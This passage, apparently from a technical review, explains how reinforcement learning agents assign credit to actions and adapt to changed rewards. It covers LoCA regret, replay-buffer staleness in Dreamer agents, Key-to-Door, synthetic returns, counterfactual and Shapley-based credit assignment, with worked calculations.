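A2C has no natural feeding behaviour, so that objection doesn't apply to *Invest*. But chance doesn't fully explain why the agent waits in the corner. If it had settled on a waiting place by chance, the five runs should have ended in different parts of the board, but all five ended at the far right. Bontrager and colleagues point out that the walk there takes about as long as Green's delay. An agent that sees only the last few frames, as in the usual setup for training on Atari games, can't count 30 steps, but it can see how far it has walked.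 Reaching the corner would then be a good cue that the payout was due, even though it didn't cause the payout.

Bontrager and colleagues do not report blocking the corner or changing the delay, either of which would help to show what the agent had learned. If the agent used the corner to time the reward, doubling the delay should make that timing less accurate.

### Why a useless action survives

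An agent can keep repeating a useless action because it never tries the alternative. Suppose an agent receives food worth 1 in every round, whatever it does, and chooses between turning and standing still by picking the action with the higher Q value. Both values start at 0, each round is a complete episode, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the agent happens to turn in the first round, Q(turn) rises to 0.1 and Q(stand) stays at 0, so it turns again. After ten rounds, Q(turn) is 0.65 and Q(stand) is still 0, even though standing still would have earned the same reward.

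Occasional random actions would eventually bring both values to 1, which would correct the false estimate but give the agent no reason to stop turning. A2C has a similar weakness because it changes its policy according to how much better an action turned out than expected. When every action does equally well, these changes average to zero. As with the useless button on the dispenser, a small penalty would break the tie.

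In *Invest*, running to the corner does lose the agent time, because it can't reinvest until it has run back. If the run takes about 30 steps each way, waiting beside the banker would allow nearly twice as many investments. But the agent would have to try waiting there often enough to learn this, and it rarely does once its policy has settled on the corner. A2C still did fairly well, averaging 69.6 points and outscoring five of the six planning programs that played the same game with access to a simulator.

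Language models can also express false beliefs about control in words. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) used a fixed list of expressions, including "my strategy" and "if I just", to detect an illusion of control in what models wrote while gambling. But a model trained on human text may produce such phrases by imitating gamblers. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out this kind of imitation. Such phrases are weaker evidence than a change in betting when the supposed strategy stops mattering.

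### An agent that keeps pressing after the lever stops paying

In an omission test, pressing a lever prevents a reward that the animal would otherwise get. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) describes a test in which food came every 20 seconds, but any lever press restarted the wait. Mice with little training soon pressed less, while mice with long training kept pressing and received less food.

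In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) reproduced this effect of training in an artificial agent. Their agent has two neural networks. The control network chooses the actions and learns from reward, while the default network learns to imitate the control network under pressure to stay simple. The control network is also penalized for departing from what the default network would do, so an action becomes harder to drop as the agent repeats it.

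The agent chose between pressing a lever and "leisure", with these payoffs:

| Phase | Lever | Leisure |
|---|---|---|
| First training | 1 half the time, otherwise 0 | 0.1 |
| Omission test | 0 | 1.1 half the time, otherwise 0.1 |
| Contingency-degradation test | 0 | 0.1 |

Moskovitz and colleagues trained the agent for between 100 and 2,000 trials, then for 750 trials with the changed payoffs, and measured how likely it still was to press the button. The longer the initial training, the more the agent pressed at the end. Removing the default network weakened this effect.

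A short calculation shows how strong the penalty can be. For a single choice with the default policy held fixed, the best compromise between reward and penalty is

odds of pressing = default odds of pressing × exp[(lever reward − leisure reward) / α]

Here α is the weight on the penalty, which was 0.1 in these simulations. Suppose the default network has come to press 99 percent of the time, or odds of 99 to 1. In the degradation test, the lever yields 0.1 less reward than leisure, so the exponential is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The odds fall only to about 36 to 1, and the agent presses 97 percent of the time. With a default of 50 percent, it would press 27 percent of the time. In the omission test, leisure yields 0.6 more reward on average, so even the agent with the 99 percent default would press only 20 percent of the time.

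(In the simulations the default network keeps learning, so these figures illustrate the pull and do not predict the measured results.)

In this calculation, the agent's payoff estimates are exactly right, yet 97 percent of the time it still presses a lever that no longer works. Continued pressing is therefore not good evidence that an agent is mistaken about what the lever does.

Stopping would not show much causal knowledge either. Moskovitz and colleagues describe contingency degradation as giving rewards regardless of the action, but in their simulation the lever stops giving rewards and leisure gives the same reward as before, which psychologists call extinction. To match the rats' free food, the simulation would have to keep the lever's reward unchanged and have leisure also give an extra reward of 1 half the time. In both of their tests, an agent could learn to stop just from the drop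 in the lever's own reward.

It is also unclear how far the effect of long training extends to people. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three experiments in which some volunteers practised a rewarded key press for three days. When pressing began to lower the chance of reward, they reduced their pressing as much as volunteers with less practice did.

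## Changing the reward to see whether the agent adjusts

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test for artificial agents. It resembles outcome devaluation, in which a rat's food loses its appeal after training. An agent learns a task with two goals, and then researchers reduce the reward for one of them. The agent experiences this change only from close by. The researchers then observe where it goes when it starts from far away.

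### Two goals and a one-way passage

The simplest version is a grid of 25 by 4 squares with a goal at each end.

| Phase | Where the agent starts | Goal 1 pays | Goal 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | anywhere | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | only near goal 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | anywhere | 1 | 2 |

In phase 2, a one-way passage keeps the agent near goal 1 whatever it does. The agent can learn that goal 1 now gives a reward of 1, but it doesn't see the rest of the grid. This resembles spoiling a rat's food while the lever is out of reach.

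The discount factor is 0.97. For an agent with each reward 12 steps away, the two goals are worth this much in phase 1:

goal 1: 4 × 0.97¹² = 2.78  goal 2: 2 × 0.97¹² = 1.39

After the change, goal 1 is worth only 0.69, so the agent should turn round. The same holds almost everywhere on the grid, because a reward loses half its value only when it is about 23 steps further away.

An agent that has learned where its actions lead and how much reward each goal gives can redo this sum as soon as it observes the new reward. A Q-learning agent stores only the value 2.78 for heading towards goal 1 from the middle. It never visits the middle in phase 2, so this value doesn't change. In phase 3 it therefore heads for goal 1 again, and the lower value has to spread back square by square, as in Murphy's corridor.

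To measure this relearning, van Seijen and colleagues pause training at regular intervals in phase 3 and start the agent roughly halfway between the goals. They record the fraction f of runs that reach goal 2 within a time limit. The LoCA regret is

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

where Δ is the number of training steps between tests. If the tests come every 1,000 steps and the fractions are 0, then 0.4, then always 1, the regret is 1,000 × (1 + 0.6) = 1,600. An agent that goes to goal 2 from the very first test has a regret of 0.

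The table compares agents that went through phases 1 and 2 with agents that started the final task untrained. Sarsa(λ) is a model-free method similar to Q-learning, except that it uses each prediction error to correct several recent estimates.

| Agent | Regret, untrained | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68,250 | 39,520 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| World model, full planning | 7,290 | 0 |
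| World model, full planning, irrelevant extra information | 32,980 | 0 |

The last agent's observations included a random feature that multiplied the number of states by five, so it learned about as slowly as Sarsa(λ). LoCA regret distinguishes the two agents, but learning speed on a single task would not.

### MuZero on a hill

MuZero learns a model of its environment and searches through possible sequences of actions before it moves. It had achieved record results on Atari games, so van Seijen and colleagues tested it on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak cart has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Goal 1 was the top of the hill, and goal 2 was standing almost still at the bottom. The one-way passage was the area close to the top, where every action pushed the cart towards goal 1.

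MuZero's LoCA regret was 2,240 at its best setting, against 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). Without the first two phases, MuZero's regret at that setting was 15,210, higher than Sarsa(λ)'s 12,550, so it had learned something useful in those phases. But even with them, its regret was well above 0. A third agent, PlaNet, never learned the task and so received no score.

It is hard to judge how far short 2,240 falls. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, 2022) point out that almost any learner will find the better goal once phase 3 lets it go everywhere. Good exploration speeds this up, with or without a world model. They therefore replaced the regret with a pass-or-fail test. An agent passes if its average return from all starting places comes close to the best possible in phase 1 and again in phase 2, when its training is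 still confined to the area near goal 1.

### Planning that doesn't reach far enough

Wan and colleagues first tried three agents that kept their world models in tables. All three learned the first task about equally fast, but only one passed. That agent had a model of single steps, and after every move it used the model to update the value of a square picked at random from the whole grid.

The second agent had the same kind of model but updated only the value of the square it was standing on. In phase 2 it was always near goal 1, so the values of squares elsewhere didn't change. Wan and colleagues think this partly explains MuZero's result, since MuZero also updates values only for situations it has visited.

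The third agent's model predicted where the agent would be two steps after an action. The second step depends on the agent's policy, which by the end of phase 1 was to head for goal 1. The model therefore predicted that the agent would take a step towards goal 2 and then step back. That was accurate in phase 1, but planning with this model cannot find a route to goal 2. In the 2020 experiments, agents with models of this kind had LoCA regrets of 24,870 when the model predicted two steps ahead and 34,770 when it predicted five, both worse than Sarsa(λ).

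In phase 2, the two agents that failed mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, while Sarsa(λ) carried on to goal 1 and collected its 1 point. The second agent probably turned back at the edge of the passage because it had lowered its values for the squares inside but still had the old high values for those just outside. An agent can therefore score lower in this test without having learned less about the change.

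### Stale memories and lost ones

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, the predecessor of the Dreamer-v3 agent that learned to press the button. Both use neural networks to learn world models from camera images. The task was to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to one of two targets in opposite corners. Both agents mastered the task in phase 1 but failed in phase 2.

The trouble lay in the replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the agent draws random samples to train its model. A network needs such a store because, if it trains only on recent experience, it tends to lose what it learned about everything else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. After the reward changes, however, the buffer still holds old visits to goal 1 with a reward of 4, alongside new ones with a reward of 1. A network that minimizes its squared error on this mixture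 will predict the average. If a share s of the visits is stale, the prediction is

4s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 3s

The predicted reward for goal 1 stays above 2, so goal 1 still looks better than goal 2, until the share of stale data drops below a third. An even mixture gives 2.5. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment in which DreamerV2 predicted roughly this value at the end of phase 2. Even an agent that plans perfectly with that prediction will go to the wrong goal.

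Emptying the buffer causes the opposite problem. Wan and colleagues emptied it at the start of phase 2 and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. DreamerV2 then learned the correct reward for goal 1. But all its new experience came from the area around that goal, and its reward predictions for the rest of the space became completely wrong. A small buffer has the same effect more gradually, as new experience replaces the old.

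### Discarding only what is out of date

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed the agent's buffer so that it discards the oldest experience near the new one, once that neighbourhood holds more than a set number. An ordinary buffer discards its oldest experience overall when it is full. To measure nearness, they train a separate network on random movement at the start, so that it places situations one action apart close together. In phase 2, visits to goal 1 with a reward of 1 therefore replace the earlier visits with a reward of 4, while the buffer keeps its memories of goal 2.

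DreamerV2 needed an extra adjustment because it learns from sequences of experience, which may pass through the area where the reward changed. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the sequences so the model could still learn how the arm moves, but blanked out the old rewards.

With this buffer, both DreamerV2 and PlaNet came close to the best possible return in phase 2. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 for goal 1 and kept its prediction for goal 2. Its planning method hadn't changed, which is strong evidence that its earlier failure came from how it updated its model.

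The timing of the test also matters. On a small grid, two agents with very large ordinary buffers briefly did almost as well as possible in phase 2 and then got worse. For a while, their buffers held more new visits to goal 1 than stale ones and still held some memories of goal 2, but eventually the memories of goal 2 disappeared too. Both agents would have passed if they had been tested only once, at the right moment.

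Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, got an agent to adjust faster by splitting up its model. The agent groups situations by the reward they give and learns a separate reward predictor for each group. When a reward looks wrong for its group, the agent clears that group's memories and retrains only that predictor. This also worked when the rewards were noisy and the floor around goal 1 became slippery. But the design suits the test well, since grouping by reward divides a LoCA task into goal 1, goal 2 and everywhere else. The agent would find it harder to handle a change that affected only part of a group.

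The repairs have been shown only on small problems, such as the arm task, where a goal is about 25 actions away on average. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) adds that LoCA tests one narrow kind of local reward change, so passing it doesn't show that an agent can generally update what has changed and keep the rest.

### Newer agents in a changed body

In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) changed the effects of actions instead of the value of a goal. Yang trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated figure walk, then doubled gravity or halved the strength of the motors. An agent that kept its whole buffer of past experiences never recovered. Between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change, its average return was 256 with doubled gravity and 173 with weak motors. Agents that cut the buffer to the latest 10,000 experiences reached 459 and 467.

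These agents could practise everywhere after the change, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent that learns of a change in one place adjusts its behaviour in another. It does show that outdated memories can hold back an agent even when it has plenty of fresh experience. After a milder rise in gravity, though, the agent that kept all its memories did better than the one that discarded old ones (about 900 against 716).

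The right choice also depends on whether the old conditions will return. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a full buffer with one that kept only the latest 10,000 experiences:

| Motors | Full buffer | Recent experience only |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently weakened | 177 | 323 |
| Alternately weak and normal | 481 | 290 |
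| Unchanged | 936 | 735 |

The damage from stale memories also varies between agents. After one motor failed, DreamerV3 with a full buffer averaged 232, while another model-based agent, TD-MPC2, stayed near 800 and gained little from forgetting.

### A good model that the policy doesn't follow

In the arm task, DreamerV2's world model was wrong. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) found that the policy failed instead in DreamerV3, where the policy and world model are separate networks. Nijjer trained DreamerV3 on four small grid puzzles in turn, with a buffer that kept all earlier experience. By the end of the three runs, its scores on the second puzzle had fallen to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the passing score of 0.6. But the world model still distinguished successful moments in that puzzle from unsuccessful ones as well as it had just after learning it.

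Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the policy, with no new experience of the puzzles. DreamerV3's usual training on imagined futures didn't restore the skill in any of the three runs, while training the policy to copy the best quarter of the imagined attempts restored it in all three. The model evidently held enough information to solve the puzzle, but the usual training didn't reliably turn it into behaviour. This evidence comes from only three runs of a small agent on simple puzzles. When memory is scarce, what the agent stores also matters. *ARROW* (2026) nearly eliminated DreamerV3's forgetting between two rounds of the same tasks by changing the contents of a buffer of the same size.

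### Adjusting without a step-by-step model

An agent can also pass some of these tests without a model of what each action does next. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe the successor representation, which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each later state s′ if it starts in state s and follows its current policy, counting later visits for less. Multiplying these expected visits M by the reward R in each state gives the value:

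V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

The agent can learn M by the same kind of step-by-step correction as Q-learning, predicting visits instead of rewards. If a reward changes, the agent only needs to replace one value of R, and V changes everywhere at once.

Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Momennejad and colleagues that shows the limits of this. People learned that one starting picture led through a second picture to $10, and another led through a different one to $1. The experimenters then swapped either the two rewards or the two routes, and showed people only the later parts of each sequence. An agent with a successor representation would then choose the right starting picture if the rewards had been swapped, but not if the routes had, because its stored predictions of what follows each starting picture would be out of date. People adjusted to both changes, but better to the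 swapped rewards, which suggests that they combine such stored predictions with a step-by-step model.

The ordinary devaluation experiments with rats changed only what an outcome was worth, so a successor representation could explain those results too. It would probably fail LoCA, however. From the middle of the grid, the phase 1 policy leads to 0.69 discounted visits to goal 1 and none to goal 2. When the reward at goal 1 drops to 1, the agent's value estimate correctly falls from 2.78 to 0.69. But because its old policy never went from there to goal 2, the agent has no stored prediction of reaching it and no reason to turn round. The two-step model failed for the same reason.

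*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves that agents that learn action values for a sufficiently rich set of rewards implicitly encode an accurate world model. A separate procedure can extract this model. The model extracted from an arm-control agent trained only to reach positions was good enough to train near-optimal policies for reaching target speeds. But the researchers, not the agent, extracted the model and planned with it, so the result doesn't show that the agent would adjust to a new reward by itself.

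### A devaluation test for language models

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment for agents built on language models. The agent would learn by reward which response to give to each cue. One copy would train briefly and an identical copy for much longer. The experimenters would then make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent. As with the rats, the agents would get no feedback during the final test.

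If the agent kept responding for the worthless outcome, it might have a poor record of which response earns what, or the cue might trigger the response too strongly. Schulz and Scheuber derive different predictions from these two explanations, which come from research on compulsive behaviour in people:

| Test | Poor knowledge of outcomes | Excessive habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | similar failure after both | failure only after long training |
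| Ask which response earns which outcome | poor answers | good answers |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | failure continues | agent adjusts |

They argue that behaviour alone does very little to narrow down the explanation, because an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways. In the arm experiments, for example, DreamerV2 failed with both a full buffer and an emptied one, and only its reward predictions showed that the faults were opposite.

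Language models are harder to test because they have read about habits and might reproduce the textbook pattern. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber would give an untrained copy a written account of the training and see whether it behaves the same way as the trained model. They put the most weight on silencing the pathway, which changes the network while the text it reads stays the same. This test works only if researchers can find separate pathways for habits and goals inside the model, and there may not be any.

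## Delayed rewards with unrelated rewards in between

In the grid and arm tasks of the LoCA tests, an agent reached a goal within a few dozen steps and received no reward on the way. Outside such tasks, the reward for an action often comes much later, after other rewards. Delay alone weakens the link between action and outcome in rats and people. Many artificial agents also receive distractor rewards, which arrive during the delay and are unrelated to the action.

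The standard test is Key-to-Door, which Hung and colleagues introduced. In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021) built a small grid-world version with three rooms. The agent spends 15 steps in the first room, where it can pick up a key but gets no reward for doing so. It then spends 60 steps in a room with apples that give a reward of 1 each. In the last room, it has 10 steps to open a door for a reward of 5, which it can do only if it took the key.

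Taking the key is a cause of the reward at the door but doesn't affect the reward from the apples. An agent that never learns this can still collect every apple and look fairly competent.

### Discounting and noise

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 70 steps away, roughly the time from key to door, keeps about half its value. A reward 500 steps away keeps about 0.7 percent (0.99⁵⁰⁰). At that distance, a door reward of 5 is worth only 0.03 to an agent standing beside the key. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 would preserve 61 percent of the door's value, but it would also discount every apple in between less.

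The apples are a problem because their total reward can vary by far more than the door's reward. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) uses ten apples and a door worth only 1. In the low-variance version, each apple is worth 1. In the high-variance version, apples are worth either 1 or 10, chosen at random and fixed for the episode.

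Suppose all ten apples in an episode have the same worth, with even odds of 1 or 10. An agent that collects them all earns either 10 or 100, so its apple income has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 45. To find out what the key is worth, one could compare the average return of n episodes with the key and n without. The standard error of the difference is

√(45²/n + 45²/n) = 45 √(2/n)

The true difference is 1, if the agent always opens the door when it has the key. For that to equal two standard errors, n must be 2 × 90² = 16,200, so the comparison takes 32,400 episodes. Even then, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. An agent that opens the door on only half of its chances would need four times as many episodes. (If each apple had its own random worth, the standard deviation would be 14.2 and 1,620 episodes of each kind would be enough.)

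### Crediting everything that follows

Temporal-difference methods, which include Q-learning, pass value back one step at a time, as in Murphy's corridor. The simplest version would need dozens of successful episodes before the door's reward began to affect the estimated value of taking the key.

Many agents speed this up with an actor-critic method, which trains a policy and a value function together. After an action, the agent makes that action more likely in proportion to G − V, where G is the return that followed and V is the return it had expected. But G includes every later reward. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to the fallacy *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, because it credits an action with whatever happens after it.

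The errors cancel when averaged over enough episodes. The agent itself decides whether to take the key, so the difference between the average returns with and without the key is its real effect under the current policy. Temporal-difference learning therefore measures an action's effect, but it may need an impractical amount of experience.

Experiments support this. Raposo and colleagues trained IMPALA, a widely used actor-critic agent, on their version of the task. It learned to collect all the apples but did not learn to take the key consistently. Mesnard and colleagues found that an ordinary actor-critic agent solved their low-variance version perfectly but needed around 3 billion steps in the high-variance version to reach an 80 percent chance of opening the door. Both versions had the same rooms and key, so the agent's difficulty came from the noise, not the length of the delay.

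### Synthetic Returns

Raposo and colleagues' remedy skips over the steps in between. Their agent stores a representation of every state in the episode so far, and trains a network to explain each reward from the current state and the earlier ones. The network minimizes

[ rₜ − g(sₜ) Σ c(sₖ) − b(sₜ) ]²

where the sum runs over all earlier states sₖ. The term b(sₜ) is the part of the reward that the current state explains by itself. Each c(sₖ) is the contribution of an earlier state. The gate g(sₜ), a number between 0 and 1, controls whether earlier states matter at this moment.

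Suppose the agent picks up the key in half its episodes and always goes to the door. The network can fit the rewards perfectly with b equal to 1 for eating an apple, a gate that opens only at the door, and c equal to 5 for picking up the key. The apples then no longer interfere, because the network fits each reward separately rather than their sum.

The agent adds c to its ordinary reward:

new reward = α c(sₜ) + β rₜ

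The weights α and β set the balance between the two. The agent now receives a reward as soon as it picks up the key, so it can learn to do so through ordinary temporal-difference learning.

With this addition, IMPALA learned to take the key and open the door while still collecting the apples. The synthetic return rose sharply when the agent picked up the key and stayed near zero in the other two rooms. In a variant with two keys, the reward was −1 for opening the door with the yellow key, −2 for opening it with the red key, and −5 for failing to open it. The agent learned to take the yellow key, so the method can also find the least bad option.

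Synthetic returns also helped on *Skiing*, an Atari game that adds up the penalties for missed gates and delivers them at the end. IMPALA failed without synthetic returns, but its best runs with them reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, about 25 times fewer than Agent57, the previous record holder. The results varied a lot from run to run and depended on the settings.

The quantity c measures how well a state predicts a later reward, which may differ from how much the agent's action contributed to it. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that if several states predict the same reward, nothing determines which of them gets the credit. Suppose the first room had a window that glowed whenever the door was already unlocked. Seeing the glow would predict the door's reward, so it would receive a synthetic return, and the agent could learn to go and look at the window even though looking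 has no effect on the door. In Key-to-Door, the best predictor is also the cause, so success there doesn't show whether the agent learned what causes reward or only what predicts it.

### Subtracting the luck

Mesnard and colleagues kept the comparison between the return and an expected value, but let the expected value use information from later in the episode. This method, counterfactual credit assignment, replaces G − V(s) with

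G − V(s, Φ)

where Φ (phi) is a summary of what happened afterwards. In high-variance Key-to-Door, a good summary would record whether the apples were worth 1 or 10. The table shows the effect for an agent that takes the key half the time, ignoring discounting. The ordinary expected value is 55.5 in every episode. With the summary, it is 10.5 when apples are cheap and 100.5 when they are valuable.

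| Key | Apples worth | Return | Ordinary credit | Credit with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taken | 1 | 11 | −44.5 | +0.5 |
| left | 1 | 10 | −45.5 | −0.5 |
| taken | 10 | 101 | +45.5 | +0.5 |
| left | 10 | 100 | +44.5 | −0.5 |

The average credit for taking the key is 0.5 in both columns. But with the ordinary method, taking the key gets negative credit whenever apples are worth little, and leaving it gets positive credit whenever they are worth a lot. With the summary, the credit favors taking the key in every episode.

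The summary must not reveal which action the agent took. If it also recorded whether the door opened, the expected values in the four rows would be 11, 10, 101 and 100. All the credits would then be zero, so the agent would learn nothing about the key. Mesnard and colleagues compare this failure to learned helplessness, because the agent would treat the outcome as pure chance.

To prevent this, they train another network to guess the action from the state and the summary, and penalize the summary to the extent that it helps the guess. They prove that if the summary carries no information about the action beyond the state, the policy updates are still right on average and the credits are no noisier than ordinary ones.

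In the high-variance task, agents with this method learned to open the door quickly and consistently, and in the low-variance task they matched the ordinary agent's perfect score. But in a simpler test with almost no noise, the method did worse than ordinary learning because the summary still contained some information about the action, so the agent treated some of the reward its own action had caused as luck.

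The method is meant to measure an action's effect after removing whatever luck the summary captures. It can fail if the guessing network is too weak to detect the action in the summary, because the penalty then disappears even though the error remains.

### Comparing the chances of each reward

Another approach is to ask how much an action changes the chance of each later reward. Counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), which Meulemans and colleagues developed in 2023, does this with a ratio. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, give the formula as

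w = P(U′ | s, a) / P(U′ | s) − 1

where U′ is a description of a later event, usually the reward itself. The agent learns these probabilities from its experience and uses w to weight the later reward.

If the agent takes the key half the time and always opens the door when it has the key, the probability of the door's reward is 1 with the key and 0.5 overall. The weight for taking the key is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1, and for leaving it 0/0.5 − 1 = −1. The chance of getting an apple's reward is the same either way, so the weight for that reward is 0 for both actions.

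This depends on describing the later event by its reward. An earlier method, hindsight credit assignment, can use the later state instead. In the apple room, the state may show that the agent is carrying the key. That state is twice as likely if the agent took the key as it is overall, so the weight is 1, and the reward for every apple eaten while carrying the key is credited to taking the key. These contributions cancel on average but bring back the noise. Mesnard and colleagues tested two forms of hindsight credit assignment, one conditioned on the later state and the other on the return. Both did poorly with the door and the apples, even in the low-variance task. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned probabilities may be the cause.

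COCOA's weight is closely related to contingency, and it measures an action's effect only when the action and the reward have no hidden common cause. An agent's own choices usually meet this condition if the state includes everything that influenced them, but the presses in the operator's logs for the useless dispenser do not. In those logs, reward has a probability of 0.72 after a press and 0.4 overall, so a press would get a weight of 0.8 even though it has no effect on the reward.

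### Skill and Luck

Li and colleagues designed a small task to show how methods fail to separate an action's effect from chance. The agent's first action takes it to one of two branches. On the Skill branch, its last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the Luck branch, a fair coin flip determines the reward, whatever the agent does last.

A good method should give the last action on the Luck branch no credit. Li and colleagues also want the first action to get more credit when it leads to a skilful win than when it leads to the coin. They compared their own method with several others under a policy that chose at random. Only theirs and the plain advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), gave zero credit to the useless last action. Only theirs also distinguished the first actions. (COCOA's formula should give zero as well, since the last action doesn't change the chance of reward. Li and colleagues'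 own table of properties says that COCOA gives no credit to actions without effect, which is hard to square with their comparison on this task.)

The plain advantage doesn't distinguish the first actions because a random policy averages 0.5 on both branches. Until the agent has learned what to do in the Skill branch, going there is no better than going to the Luck branch.

The causal method takes an episode that has already happened and replays it with some of the actions replaced by fresh choices from the agent's policy. If Y is the original return and Y_Z the return after replacing the actions in a set Z, the loss from the replacement is

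f(Z) = Y − Y_Z

To divide the credit among T actions, Li and colleagues use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out what a group of players has earned together:

φₜ = Σ [ |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! ] × [ f(Z with t) − f(Z) ]

The sum runs over every set Z of the other actions. In effect, the formula replaces the actions one by one in every possible order and averages the extra loss from replacing action t.

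The calculation is short if the first and last actions are the only ones. Suppose the agent went to the Skill branch and made the winning choice, so Y is 1:

| Replaced action | Expected reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 0 |
| first | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| last | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the first action is replaced with a random one, the agent still reaches the Skill branch half the time, where its winning choice earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it reaches the Luck branch, where the average reward is 0.5, so the expected reward is 0.75. Replacing the first action therefore lowers the expected reward by 0.25 if it is replaced before the last action, and by nothing if it is replaced after. Its credit is the average of the two, 0.125. Replacing the last action lowers the expected reward by 0.5 if it is replaced first and by 0.25 if it is replaced second, so its credit is 0.375.

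Now suppose the agent went to the Luck branch and won the coin toss, which happened as soon as it arrived. Replacing only the last action leaves the reward at 1, because the replay keeps the same coin toss. Replacing the first action lowers the expected reward to 0.75, whether or not the last action changes too. The last action therefore gets zero credit and the first gets 0.25.

In this small version, the first action gets more credit for a lucky win than for a skilful one. After a loss due to bad luck it gets −0.25, so over many coin tosses its credit averages zero, below the 0.125 it gets for the skilful win. The ordering that Li and colleagues want holds on average but not in every episode.

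### Learning from causal credit

Li and colleagues prove that their credits change the policy in the same direction, on average, as ordinary returns do. Any advantage in learning must therefore come from reducing noise or spreading credit faster. They added the credits to PPO, the model-free method that failed to learn to press the button without a curriculum, and compared this version with ordinary PPO and other methods.

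In a 100-step version of Skill and Luck with no added noise, several other methods did as well as the causal method or better. When every reward carried noise with a standard deviation of 3, the causal method beat all of them. In another 100-step task, only the first action affected the final reward, and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The causal method found the best policy in every run, while REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, found it in about 58 percent of runs and PPO in 5 percent.

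A third task tested delay without relying on noise. The agent had to make up to 25 correct moves in a row to earn the full reward, but at every point it could take a shortcut for about half as much. Every agent started with one successful episode in memory. Once the chain reached 15 moves, all the other methods failed, while the causal method kept working, though less reliably on the longest chains. The causal method failed without a special memory that replayed the episodes with the most causal credit. It also needed 16 simulated replays for each real episode, so it used fewer episodes than the other methods but not less simulation in total.

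Li and colleagues also examined DoorKey, an environment where the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. Compared with random moves, every step got roughly equal credit, because one mistake could ruin the plan. When they instead compared the steps with a navigator that always walked towards the goal but ignored walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, since the navigator would have taken them anyway. Picking up the key got about as much credit as unlocking the door in both comparisons, although it earned no reward at the time.

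The credit an action deserves therefore depends on what the agent would have done instead. This method measures an action's effect in a particular episode more directly than the others, but it needs a simulator that can return to earlier states. The tests were also small, and none used Atari games or simulated robots.

### Editing a recorded episode

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulator with a learned model, called a counterfactual world model, that takes a recorded episode and predicts how it would have changed under different actions. This model can copy the apples' rewards from the recording and change only what depends on the key, whereas an ordinary world model has to generate the apples in an imagined episode.

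The agent creates several altered versions of each recorded episode and credits each version with its return minus the average return of the others. If a recorded episode with the key earned 101 and three altered versions without it earned 100 each, the episode with the key gets a credit of 1. Ordinary imagined episodes without the key would have earned either 10 or 100, depending on the apples they contained.

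The paper's best-known figure, a success rate of 99.99 percent after about a million steps, comes from a different task called task interleaving. In this task, the agent chooses between two objects in each of several contexts. It sees the result of a choice only when it returns to that context, and it may make other choices in the meantime. The same algorithm reached 93.58 percent with an ordinary world model and 82.01 percent with no model.

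On a simplified Key-to-Door task with 43 steps, the counterfactual model had a success rate of 98.16 percent and ordinary PPO 98.10 percent. The scores varied by 0.70 and 1.91 points between runs, so the difference is not evidence that the new method succeeds more often, though it may be steadier. COCOA's results varied much more. The counterfactual model also had an advantage not included in the step counts, because Kim and colleagues had trained it on tens of thousands of examples, in pairs that showed different actions under the same chance events.

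In a modified version of the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, they trained an ordinary world model on recorded play, without such pairs. They then inferred the random input that would make the model reproduce each recorded frame, and reran the model with the same input but a different action. The agent hit 3.77 percent of obstacles, compared with 7.89 percent for one using the same model without the recordings. PPO, which used no model, hit 3.27 percent.

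Reusing the same luck helps most clearly when luck adds the same amount to every action's reward. In a simple choice task with heavy noise, it made the policy updates about 45 times less variable. When luck changed which action was best, and there was no shared luck to remove, reusing it made the updates 3.45 times more variable.

### More than one possible counterfactual

Kim and colleagues point out that the probabilities of what follows each action don't determine what would have happened in a particular episode. In the Luck branch, for example, the coin could be flipped when the agent arrives or only after its last action, and the agent would win half the time either way.

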